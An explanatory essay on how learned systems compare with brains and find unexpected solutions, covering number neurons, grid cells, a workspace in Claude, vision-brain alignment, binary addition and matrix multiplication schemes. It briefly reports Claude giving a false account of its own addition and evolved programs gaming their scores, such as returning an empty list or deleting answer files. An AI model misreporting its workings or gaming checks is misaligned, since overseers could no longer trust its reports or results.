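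*Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports similar neurons in surgical patients doing simple calculations. More of them were tuned to numbers of dots than to written numerals.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's features for higher character counts are also active over larger ranges, and they point out that biological number perception has the same property. Probes that read the count from Claude's early layers had a typical error of 5 characters. The widening in Claude may follow a different rule from the widening in the brain. If every token added a small independent error to the count, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so a line four times as long would have twice the error. In the monkeys' neurons, the width grows in proportion to the number, so it would be four times as large.

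The circles that language models use in arithmetic do not lose precision in this way. On GPT-J's circle with period 10, 93 and 94 are exactly as far apart as 3 and 4. No number neuron described so far works like that, but nobody knows whether brains have a separate code for last digits. Kutter and colleagues could not have found one, because they used only single-digit numbers.

### How rats keep track of position

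Brains use circular codes for location. A place cell, found in the hippocampus, is active when an animal is in one particular area of its surroundings. A grid cell, found in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, is active at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups that share the same lattice spacing. One group therefore indicates where the animal is within a repeating tile but not which tile it is in.

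In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (2008), Fiete, Burak and Brookings analysed this as a residue number system, which identifies a number by several remainders, as in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose an animal runs along a straight track and has three groups of grid cells, with periods of 30, 40 and 50 cm:

| Position | Period 30 | Period 40 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 cm | 20 | 30 | 30 |
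| 25 cm further on | 20 + 25 = 45, so 15 | 30 + 25 = 55, so 15 | 30 + 25 = 55, so 5 |
| Check: 255 cm | 15 | 15 | 5 |

No single group can reliably distinguish positions more than 50 cm apart, but the combination of all three remainders does not repeat until 600 cm. The range multiplies as groups are added. To update the position, each group adds the same distance and wraps round, without passing a carry to another group. Fiete and colleagues calculated that the real code could cover far more ground than a rat does, which would leave spare capacity for correcting errors.

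In *Toroidal Topology of Population Activity in Grid Cells*, Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded many grid cells from one group at once. The cells' joint activity lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, as expected if they represent position with two circular coordinates, one for each dimension of the floor. This is close to how trained networks represent numbers on several circles in modular addition, so Quanta Magazine's claim that human neurons do not work like that needs a qualification.

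The likeness is weaker for the steps that follow. The clock algorithm combines two numbers by multiplying waves. In the leading models of grid cells, a bump of activity slides across a sheet of neurons as the animal moves, so the sum builds up over time. Fiete and colleagues worked out what the grid-cell code could do, but how the rest of the brain reads it remains uncertain. According to a rival account, the groups of cells with large periods locate the animal roughly and those with small periods refine the position. That would be closer to GPT-J's periods of 100, 10, 5 and 2 than to the scattered frequencies of the modular addition networks.

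Researchers have also trained networks to track their own position and found units that look like grid cells, which would suggest that the task itself favours such a code. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained thousands of these networks and concluded that the grid-like units depend on particular choices the researchers made, such as the form of the network's output. The agreement between network and brain may therefore partly reflect choices made by people who already knew what they hoped to find. This objection doesn't apply to Claude's character counting or to the circles in modular addition, because nobody designed those networks to resemble a brain.

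### A workspace inside a language model

Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. When information enters a shared workspace, the workspace broadcasts it to all the processors, and the person can then talk about it, reason with it and act on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has developed something with a similar function.

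They started from what a model could say. For each layer, they measured how a small change to a token's running vector alters the final vectors at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

Combined with the unembedding matrix, J gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving a vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. The averaging picks out what the model is generally likely to output, rather than effects specific to one prompt. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

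These directions also carry reasoning steps that the model does not write out. The values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order while the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In a question about the number of legs an ant has, replacing the "ant" direction with the "spider" direction changed the answer from 6 to 8. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way as the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Removing the strongest directions hardly affected simple classification, but accuracy on questions that need two steps of recall fell to nearly zero when the removal was strongest. Claude needs the number of characters in a line for routine line breaking, but this count enters the J-space only if the task requires the model to use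 it deliberately.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, compare the two systems with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic published alongside the paper. They welcome the likeness but list several differences. About 25 of the J-space's directions are active at once, though these may amount to only six or so ideas, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The brain probably has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with everything else. The brain also keeps its workspace active through loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token.

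The Anthropic team also tested whether entry into the J-space is all-or-none, like the brain's response to a faint stimulus, which either becomes sudden and widespread or dies away. They mixed the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other.

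Patrick Butlin and three other commentators accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but doubt that the evidence establishes a single workspace. The accessible concepts might reach the rest of the network by many unrelated routes. The wide influence of the directions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method selects directions for their influence on later outputs. And the theory requires the workspace to connect separate expert modules, but the researchers did not find such modules. Neel Nanda, commenting separately, replicated the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but takes no position on whether it resembles the brain's.

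The replacement experiments make the functional similarity hard to dismiss. The claim is about access to information, and leaves open whether a model experiences anything. It is also relevant to Claude's false account of how it did addition, which Dehaene and Naccache compare with experiments in which people confidently explain a choice they never made. People's descriptions of how they think, like a network's, can therefore differ from what actually happens.

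### The best image models predict monkey neurons less well

Vision allows more direct comparisons, since researchers can show the same pictures to networks and to animals. About a decade ago, networks trained to name objects turned out to predict surprisingly well how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that helps to recognise objects. As networks got better at naming objects, they also got better at predicting these responses. Many hoped that engineers, by building better networks, would also explain biological vision.

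Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that more accurate networks are no longer better at predicting how neurons in the brain respond. In the standard test, researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's units to each recorded neuron's responses to some images, then predict its responses to others. Scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, until networks got about 70% right and explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses. As accuracy has risen further, the best score at each level of accuracy has fallen.

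They found the same reversal in other recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. This time they compared hundreds of networks from one public library, all with final training on ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet that five people had spent a year labelling, 111 of the networks, or 30%, scored within the human range, and four scored above it. Those four belonged to the EVA family. EVA-02, from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

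Linsley and colleagues compared the parts of an image that people and neural networks use to recognise objects. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the regions that would help a partner recognise the object. The researchers then calculated how strongly each pixel affected each network's decision and correlated the resulting maps with the human ones. The best-matching network captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less, and some relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

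The researchers also split the networks at the turning point and looked for design choices that explained the scores. Accuracy and the amount of training data predicted how well the less accurate networks matched the neurons. Among the more accurate networks, none of accuracy, amount of training data, size or type of architecture predicted the match. The evidence is correlational and comes from existing networks, so it does not establish that accuracy itself causes the decline.

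A network can be both accurate and similar to the brain. When the team trained networks to name objects and match the human maps at the same time, a method they call harmonization, the networks became better at predicting the monkeys' neurons. So the difference comes from ordinary training rather than from artificial units as such. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps to name photos from the internet, including many that people ignore.

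### Useful patterns that people barely see

Some of the patterns that networks use are nearly invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people still see the same object, but a network gives it a different label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that these changes can contain information useful for recognising real objects, although many researchers had regarded the network's response as a malfunction.

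"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with small photos from ten classes. The researchers faintly altered each photo until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, which became its new label. To a person, the resulting training set is full of mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class received the label of the next one on the list, so anyone who learned from the visible objects would give the wrong answer. The new network still got about 44% right. It could only have learned this from the faint alterations, which must resemble something in ordinary photos.

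Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that much of networks' weakness to adversarial changes comes from overlap between feature directions, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large false signal. In small networks, they could increase or reduce this weakness by controlling the overlap. On this view, some adversarial changes exploit the overlap and not a real pattern in the world. Both explanations can be true, since overlap would not explain how a new network trained on altered photos learns to recognise unaltered ones.

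The changes also influence people slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. The difference between people and networks is therefore partly one of degree, though it is large, since an alteration that slightly biases a person's guess can completely change a network's answer.

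Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonized networks respond to such attacks more like people do. This again suggests that the training data and goals cause much of the difference.

### What a similarity score measures

The falling scores in vision seem to contradict *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues gave vision models a set of pictures and language models the matching captions, listed each item's nearest neighbours inside each model, and counted how many neighbours the lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. However, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that indicates weak agreement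 or strong agreement hidden by noise.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks get higher similarity scores by chance. After they corrected for this using shuffled data, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still converged on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. This weaker convergence is compatible with very different methods, since two networks may both place "dog" near "wolf" without computing anything else in the same way.

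A further problem with comparing networks to people and brains is that researchers usually adjust each network to the data before scoring it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best score then identifies the right model. They used 4.5 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three photos. After fitting 20 vision networks to these judgements, they used one network at a time to generate artificial answers as variable as real people's. They then fitted all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, to those answers again from scratch.

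If the procedure worked, it should have picked the network that had generated the answers. Even with millions of artificial judgements, it did so less than 80% of the time. More data did not remove the errors, and some networks were picked too often. The main cause was the fitting, which changed how each network arranged the images and made different networks look alike. A success rate near 80% is still far above the 5% expected from guessing, but these simulations always included the true model among the candidates, which studies of real people almost certainly do not.

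*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with 19 visual regions of the brain, using scans of ten people watching more than a thousand three-second videos. Here too, models with quite different designs and training had scores too close to separate. By that test alone, the best models might seem to match the brain, because weighted sums of their units, fitted to the scans, predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

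They then added a stricter requirement. Activity in one person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, resembles activity in another person's V1 more than activity in areas that handle complex shapes. Each region has its own profile of this kind:

profile of region r = [similarity of r to region 1, similarity of r to region 2, …]

The profiles were very stable from one person to the next. A model layer that works like V1 should therefore have V1's whole profile, not just a high score for V1. No model matched people's profiles as closely as those profiles matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest ordinary scores but matched most of the profiles poorly.

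V-JEPA 2 also shows that new models do not always score worse, although the results of Linsley and colleagues might suggest that they do. Linsley and colleagues compared networks that name objects in still images with single neurons in monkeys, while Höfling and colleagues used videos and human brain scans. Both studies found that good performance no longer guarantees similarity to the brain. But a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so a model could match every profile without using the brain's algorithm, which makes the profiles much better for ruling models out than for confirming them.

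### Which differences are established

Image networks and people clearly differ at Marr's highest level, which concerns what a system computes. They use different information in the same picture, so altering the picture can change a network's answer without changing a person's. This is the best-supported difference because it is based on behaviour rather than on a similarity score. It holds for networks with ordinary training, and harmonization reduces it.

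Whether networks' representations and algorithms differ from the brain's depends on the comparison. Claude adds two-digit numbers differently from the column procedure, and the experiments that suppressed its features support this well. Whether it also differs from a practised adult adding in her head is an open question, because nobody has followed neurons through a sum like 36 + 59 in enough detail to compare the steps. Animals and networks both represent position with several periodic codes at once, which suggests similar methods, though they probably update the codes differently. In vision, no model has reproduced the profiles of brain regions, which suggests that the models' representations differ from the brain's but doesn't reveal which computations differ.

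Transformers and brains are obviously built differently, but we can infer little about their methods from that. A transformer has no spiking neurons and no loops within a single pass, yet Claude came to represent counts with ranges that widen as the count grows, as an animal's number neurons do. It also developed a small store of information it can report and reason with.

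## What makes a solution unanticipated

A solution is unanticipated if it works but the people who set up the training did not intend it, predict it or look for it. They can be surprised by a method that any engineer would recognise, and they can expect one that is unlike anything in the brain. Calling a solution unanticipated therefore requires evidence of what they expected, which researchers seldom write down before training.

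*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise similarly, as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected from intuition, experience or theory. It collects stories from digital evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies candidate designs with random changes and favours those with the best scores. Most neural networks are trained differently, but in both cases people choose how to score the results without specifying how to achieve a good score.

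### Adding binary numbers without carrying

The programmer Casey Primozic described both what he had expected and what he found in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023). He trained small networks to add two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255, written with eight binary digits). Sums above 255 wrap around to 0, so the task is addition modulo 256. Each network received the 16 digits, with 0 written as −1 and 1 as +1, and had to output the eight digits of the answer.

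Primozic expected the network to imitate a binary adder, the kind of circuit that computers use. For each place, a few logic gates combine the two digits with the carry from the place to the right, then output one digit of the answer and a new carry. A carry may have to pass through every place, as it does when adding 1 to 11111111 turns all eight digits into 0. So Primozic thought the network might well need at least eight layers. He began with five layers and several thousand parameters (the weights, plus a constant for each neuron) and wasn't sure that would be enough.

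The network he started with was larger than it needed to be, so he kept removing layers and neurons until he had three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, with 422 parameters. Networks of this size still sometimes learned to add perfectly, according to his checks.

To find out how, Primozic repeatedly rounded weights that were already close to simple values such as 0, 0.5 or 1, and let training adjust the rest. In the first layer, the weights within a neuron tended to double from one digit to the next, and matching digits of the two numbers mostly had the same weight. In one neuron, for example, the same three digits of each number had weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. He recognised the pattern from digital-to-analogue converters, which are circuits that turn binary digits into a single voltage.

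Doubling weights add the two numbers in one step. A digit d enters the network as 2d − 1, so with ideal weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, the number a contributes 2a − 255 to the weighted sum. For two numbers a and b,

weighted sum = 2(a + b) − 510

For 75 and 214, which add up to 289, this gives 68. The neuron now holds a quantity that depends only on the total.

The network then has to turn the total back into digits. When you count upwards in binary, the ones digit goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and repeats every two numbers. The twos digit goes 0, 0, 1, 1 and repeats every four. Each further digit has twice the period of the one before, and is always 0 in the first half of its period and 1 in the second. To find a digit of the answer, it is enough to know where the total falls in that digit's wave:

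| Value of the digit's place | Period of its wave | Position of 289 in the wave | Half of the wave | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 33 | First | 0 |
| 64 | 128 | 33 | First | 0 |
| 32 | 64 | 33 | Second | 1 |
| 16 | 32 | 1 | First | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | First | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | First | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | First | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Second | 1 |

The digits are 00100001, which is 33 in binary, the correct answer after wrapping round (289 − 256). The network does not have to subtract 256, because every wave's period divides 256, so 289 and 33 have the same position in all eight waves.

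Adding 75 and 214 in binary columns takes six carries, four of them in a row. With waves, each digit can be computed without first computing another, because the total already includes the effect of every carry. The computer that runs the network does carry when it adds up the weighted inputs, since its circuits are binary adders, but the network has no step that passes a carry from one place to the next.

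The method requires precision because the highest digit changes from 0 to 1 between totals of 127 and 128, while a smooth wave with a period of 256 hardly moves over a single step. Primozic found that the two later layers make the waves steeper, pushing the outputs towards −1 and 1. For some digits, they also combine waves of different periods to make one that no first-layer neuron produces.

### How much the design helped

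The first layer used an activation function (the nonlinear step in each neuron) that Primozic had designed. Its graph looks like one period of a flattened sine wave, which made a wave-based solution easier to find.

Primozic had designed the activation function for logic gates. With it, one neuron can compute any logical function of two inputs, including "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A single ReLU neuron can't compute "exclusive or", because its output never falls as its weighted sum rises. As the number of inputs equal to 1 goes from 0 to 1 to 2, "exclusive or" goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, which is a small wave. A function that suits logic gates therefore also suits reading digits from waves, and the trained network used it for this on a larger scale than Primozic had in mind.

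When Primozic replaced the function with an ordinary sine, the network learned much the same solution. Both versions provide a wave, so the comparison does not show whether a network of standard neurons would learn this method. Primozic acknowledged that the solution might be a fluke of his architecture. His evidence that the network uses the method consists of weights, plots of neuron outputs and this retraining. It does not include the replacement tests that Nanda and colleagues ran on the clock algorithm.

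He wrote down his expectation only after he knew the result, so he may have remembered it as more definite than it was. But he chose the first network before he knew the result, and its size suggests that he did expect the task to be hard. His companion post *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* also supports his account. It depicts an artificial neuron as a cube whose corners stand for combinations of true and false, so he was used to thinking of neurons as logic gates.

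### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson used digital evolution to design an electronic circuit. The experiment became one of the best-known examples of an unconventional solution. He used a chip whose cells can act as different logic gates and connect to their neighbours in different ways, depending on settings in the chip's memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

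Thompson allowed the circuit 100 cells and no clock or other component that could measure time. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle lasts a thousandth of a second for one tone and a ten-thousandth for the other. The cells therefore had to measure times tens of thousands of times longer than their own delays. Thompson reports that many people thought this impossible.

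The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a complete setting of the cells. A computer loaded each setting onto the real chip, played it five seconds of tones and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. Higher-scoring settings had more offspring, each made by mixing the bits of two parents and making a few random changes. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

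Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant and checking whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet the circuit performed badly when he held that cell constant. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

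The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it had experienced during evolution, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, but Thompson's figures suggest a milder dependence.

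The circuit is also a less clear case of an unanticipated solution than Primozic's adder. Human designers usually divide a circuit into modules and synchronize the parts with a clock, because otherwise they could not work out what the circuit will do. Thompson left out these constraints so that the search could exploit any physical behavior of the silicon. He hoped for an unconventional circuit but did not foresee how this one would work.

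*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of the experiment on a modern chip. The original success was therefore not a one-off, though the second circuit might rely on different physical effects.

### Four kinds of unexpected solution

Primozic's adder and Thompson's circuit surprised people for different reasons. The adder's principle is familiar to engineers and would work on any computer that can run the network. Thompson's circuit relied on properties of the chip that do not appear in any diagram of its logic.

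Other solutions earn a high score without doing the job. GenProg, which repairs software by digital evolution, once had to fix a sorting program. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers' tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

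The word "unanticipated" can therefore cover at least four different things:

| Kind of solution | Example | Does it do the intended job? | Does it work in other settings? | Had anyone described the principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mathematics in an unexpected place | Primozic's adder, the clock algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics new to everyone | Some matrix multiplication schemes | Yes | Yes | No |
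| Use of an accident of the setting | Thompson's circuit | Yes | Only in part | Not as a design |
| A high score that misses the purpose | GenProg's empty list | No | No | It does not matter |

New mathematics is the hardest of these to establish, because someone has to show that nobody had the idea earlier. Some cases also combine old and new mathematics. The Chinese Remainder Theorem is centuries old, but McCracken and colleagues devised the approximate version they use to describe networks.

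Whether a solution exploits an accident or misses the purpose can depend on what people want it for. Thompson's circuit would have been satisfactory if he had needed only one, working on one laboratory bench, but it would have failed as a design for a factory to copy onto thousands of chips. The score did not distinguish between these aims because he tested every candidate in the same corner of a single chip. He planned to test future candidates on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit tied to one chip would score badly.

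An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, belongs in both categories. Simulated creatures had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The networks that evolved to control them ignored most of what the creatures could sense and still scored well. The researchers had always presented food and poison in alternation, so a network only had to expect the opposite of its last result. This solution exploited an accident of the setting and missed the experiment's purpose, which was to study learning. Randomising the order solved the problem.

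A solution can rely on its setting and still be reliable. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for selecting one of several input signals. The set seemed to have too few rules to work, but it passed every possible test because it used the order in which the software evaluated the rules. As long as that order is fixed, the solution is as reliable as a longer one. Primozic's network similarly relied on a wave-shaped function that is always available to it.

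Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers submitted in response to a call for anecdotes. Such a collection can show that these kinds of surprise occur, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common kind is a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what their score measured.

### "No one would have looked for it"

People were surprised that training found a method like the clock algorithm, and they sometimes say that no one would have looked for it. The mathematics was already known, though. Fourier analysis on finite groups, which describes how waves behave under operations such as modular addition, was in textbooks long before anyone trained a transformer.

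Quanta Magazine reports that Power told her audience "This is weird" when she presented the OpenAI team's results. She was reacting to grokking, not to the network's use of trigonometry, which Nanda and colleagues explained only later.

The phrase is more accurate if it means that people had no motive to design the solution. A computer's processor can already add two numbers and take the remainder, so a programmer has no reason to store cosines and score 113 candidate answers. Mathematicians knew the mathematics behind the clock algorithm but had no use for it in such a simple task.

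People and automatic searches also tend to arrive at different solutions. Lehman and colleagues describe small robots, built by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, with two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known design connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards a light. Watson and Ficici initially asked whether evolution would find this design, but many of their robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops, and some backed into it. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible settings produces spinning, while the well-known design needs a delicate balance between the wheels. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

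A person designing such a robot looks for a mechanism that is easy to explain, while a search that makes small changes is more likely to find one that many different settings produce. Something similar may have happened in Primozic's network. A chain of logic gates works only when many weights across several layers are right at the same time, but a single neuron whose weights roughly double from one input to the next already produces a useful wave.

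The phrase also went out of date quickly. Once Nanda and colleagues had explained the clock algorithm, other researchers looked for waves in networks that multiply or draw letters, and found them. The interpretability company Goodfire still introduces the circles in language models by suggesting that readers might expect numbers to lie along an internal ruler or to be in binary. Goodfire already knew the answer when it made this guess about readers, so the guess is weak evidence of what anyone had expected. Expecting a ruler is also partly right, since the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to language models includes a straight line.

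### The hindsight objection

The clock algorithm can look obvious once someone explains how well it suits a network. One could therefore object that "unanticipated" only means the researchers had not thought hard enough, and that their surprise is not evidence about networks.

Lehman and colleagues answer that people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Readers who find a solution obvious usually do so after reading the explanation. Lehman and colleagues think the experimenters are generally in a good position to report whether they were surprised.

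This reply is a convincing defence of the experimenters, but it shows only that their surprise was real, not that a better-informed person could not have predicted the solution. Experimenters can also misremember in the other direction, exaggerating how certain they were of the wrong answer because it makes a better story. Lehman and colleagues add that many programs have outcomes that nobody can predict without running them, but this general result does not show that any particular solution was unforeseeable.

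Better evidence comes from expectations that other people can check. In an experiment by Grabowski and colleagues, digital organisms gained points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could sense the trail beneath them and the direction of each turn, but not where the trail ended. The researchers reasoned that even the best organism would have to take one penalised step past the end. But one organism evolved a way to count its steps, stopped exactly at the end of the trail, and got a perfect score. Readers can see for themselves that the researchers' reasoning overlooked counting, so they don't have to rely on how surprised the researchers remember being.

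Another test of the objection is whether hindsight about one network helps people predict the next. Researchers who knew about the waves in modular addition at first missed the matching pattern in multiplication. McCracken and colleagues, who also knew the clock algorithm, predicted that networks would use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem but found an approximate version. The earlier result had led them to the right family of methods, but they predicted the wrong method within it.

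## Algorithms and chess ideas that learned systems gave to people

Researchers had to take a network apart to find the clock algorithm, because the method existed only in its weights. Other learned systems output solutions that people can read, such as a list of formulas or a chess move. People can use these solutions, and often check them, without knowing how the system found them. For example, DeepMind built AlphaTensor in 2022 to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Its network is as opaque as any other, but anyone who can expand brackets can check the formulas it found.

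### Strassen's seven multiplications

To multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) A and B, you pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching entries and add the products. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top right entry of the result is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where a₁₂ is the entry of A in row 1 and column 2. Each of the four entries in the result takes two multiplications, so the textbook method takes eight in total.

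In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could manage with fewer than eight, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). He found a way to do it with seven:

| The seven products | The four entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
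| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For example, m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave the correct top right entry.

The scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method needs four, so it isn't worth using on 2 × 2 matrices of ordinary numbers. It helps with larger matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. If you cut a 4 × 4 matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks, the formulas still hold with blocks in place of numbers. Each of the seven block products takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. Every doubling of the size multiplies the count by 7, so for n × n matrices it grows like n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.807, instead of n³. Adding two blocks takes only one addition per entry, so the additions don't affect the exponent.

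In the same way, any scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log₄ r:

| Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3 |
| 49 | 2.807 |
| 48 | 2.792 |
| 47 | 2.777 |

Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves about 2% at each level of the recursion, and the savings compound. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the recursion has six levels, because 4⁶ = 4,096, and the total number of multiplications falls by 12%. Halving the total would require matrices with more than 10²⁰ rows.

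### How AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve search

Each of Strassen's products multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B. Further weights determine how much each product contributes to each entry of the result. A scheme for 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications is therefore a list of 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 numbers. The scheme is correct if every unwanted product of entries cancels and the 64 wanted ones remain.

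AlphaTensor turned the search for such a list into a single-player game. The board is a table of 4,096 numbers, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. The number is 1 if the product of those entries of A and B belongs in that entry of the result, and 0 if it doesn't. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. The goal is to make every number zero in as few moves as possible. DeepMind trained a network on the system's own games and on artificial examples to suggest promising moves and estimate how many more moves were needed. The list of moves from a good game is the scheme, while what the network learned about choosing moves stays in its weights.

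AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so an unwanted product that appears twice cancels out. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found many different schemes with 49 multiplications, as the mathematics blog cp4space (2022) reported, and improved on the best known schemes for some other matrix sizes.

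AlphaEvolve searches for programs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score the new versions, and a database uses the scores to select which programs to build on next. This resembles the digital evolution behind Thompson's circuit, except that the changes come from language models trained on human writing and code rather than from chance.

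For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for schemes by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, here applied to a scheme's coefficients. AlphaEvolve made 15 rounds of changes to this program, including its starting values and the formula that penalises errors. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the resulting programs matched the best known scheme for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. It singles out the scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 48 multiplications.

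That scheme uses complex numbers, which contain the square root of −1, even when the matrices do not. Davis (2025), who says he is no expert on the subject, objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that this makes the scheme less practical. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the scheme needs between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers. Davis was right about the original scheme, but Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the problem the same year by working on the formulas alone. Their variant, listed in the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, also uses 48 multiplications, but its coefficients are ordinary fractions.

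People can also check the solution without the system. Soon after the announcement, a contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, reduced the check to showing that 16 very long polynomials, one for each entry of the result, simplify to zero. An ordinary algebra program can do that in a few seconds.

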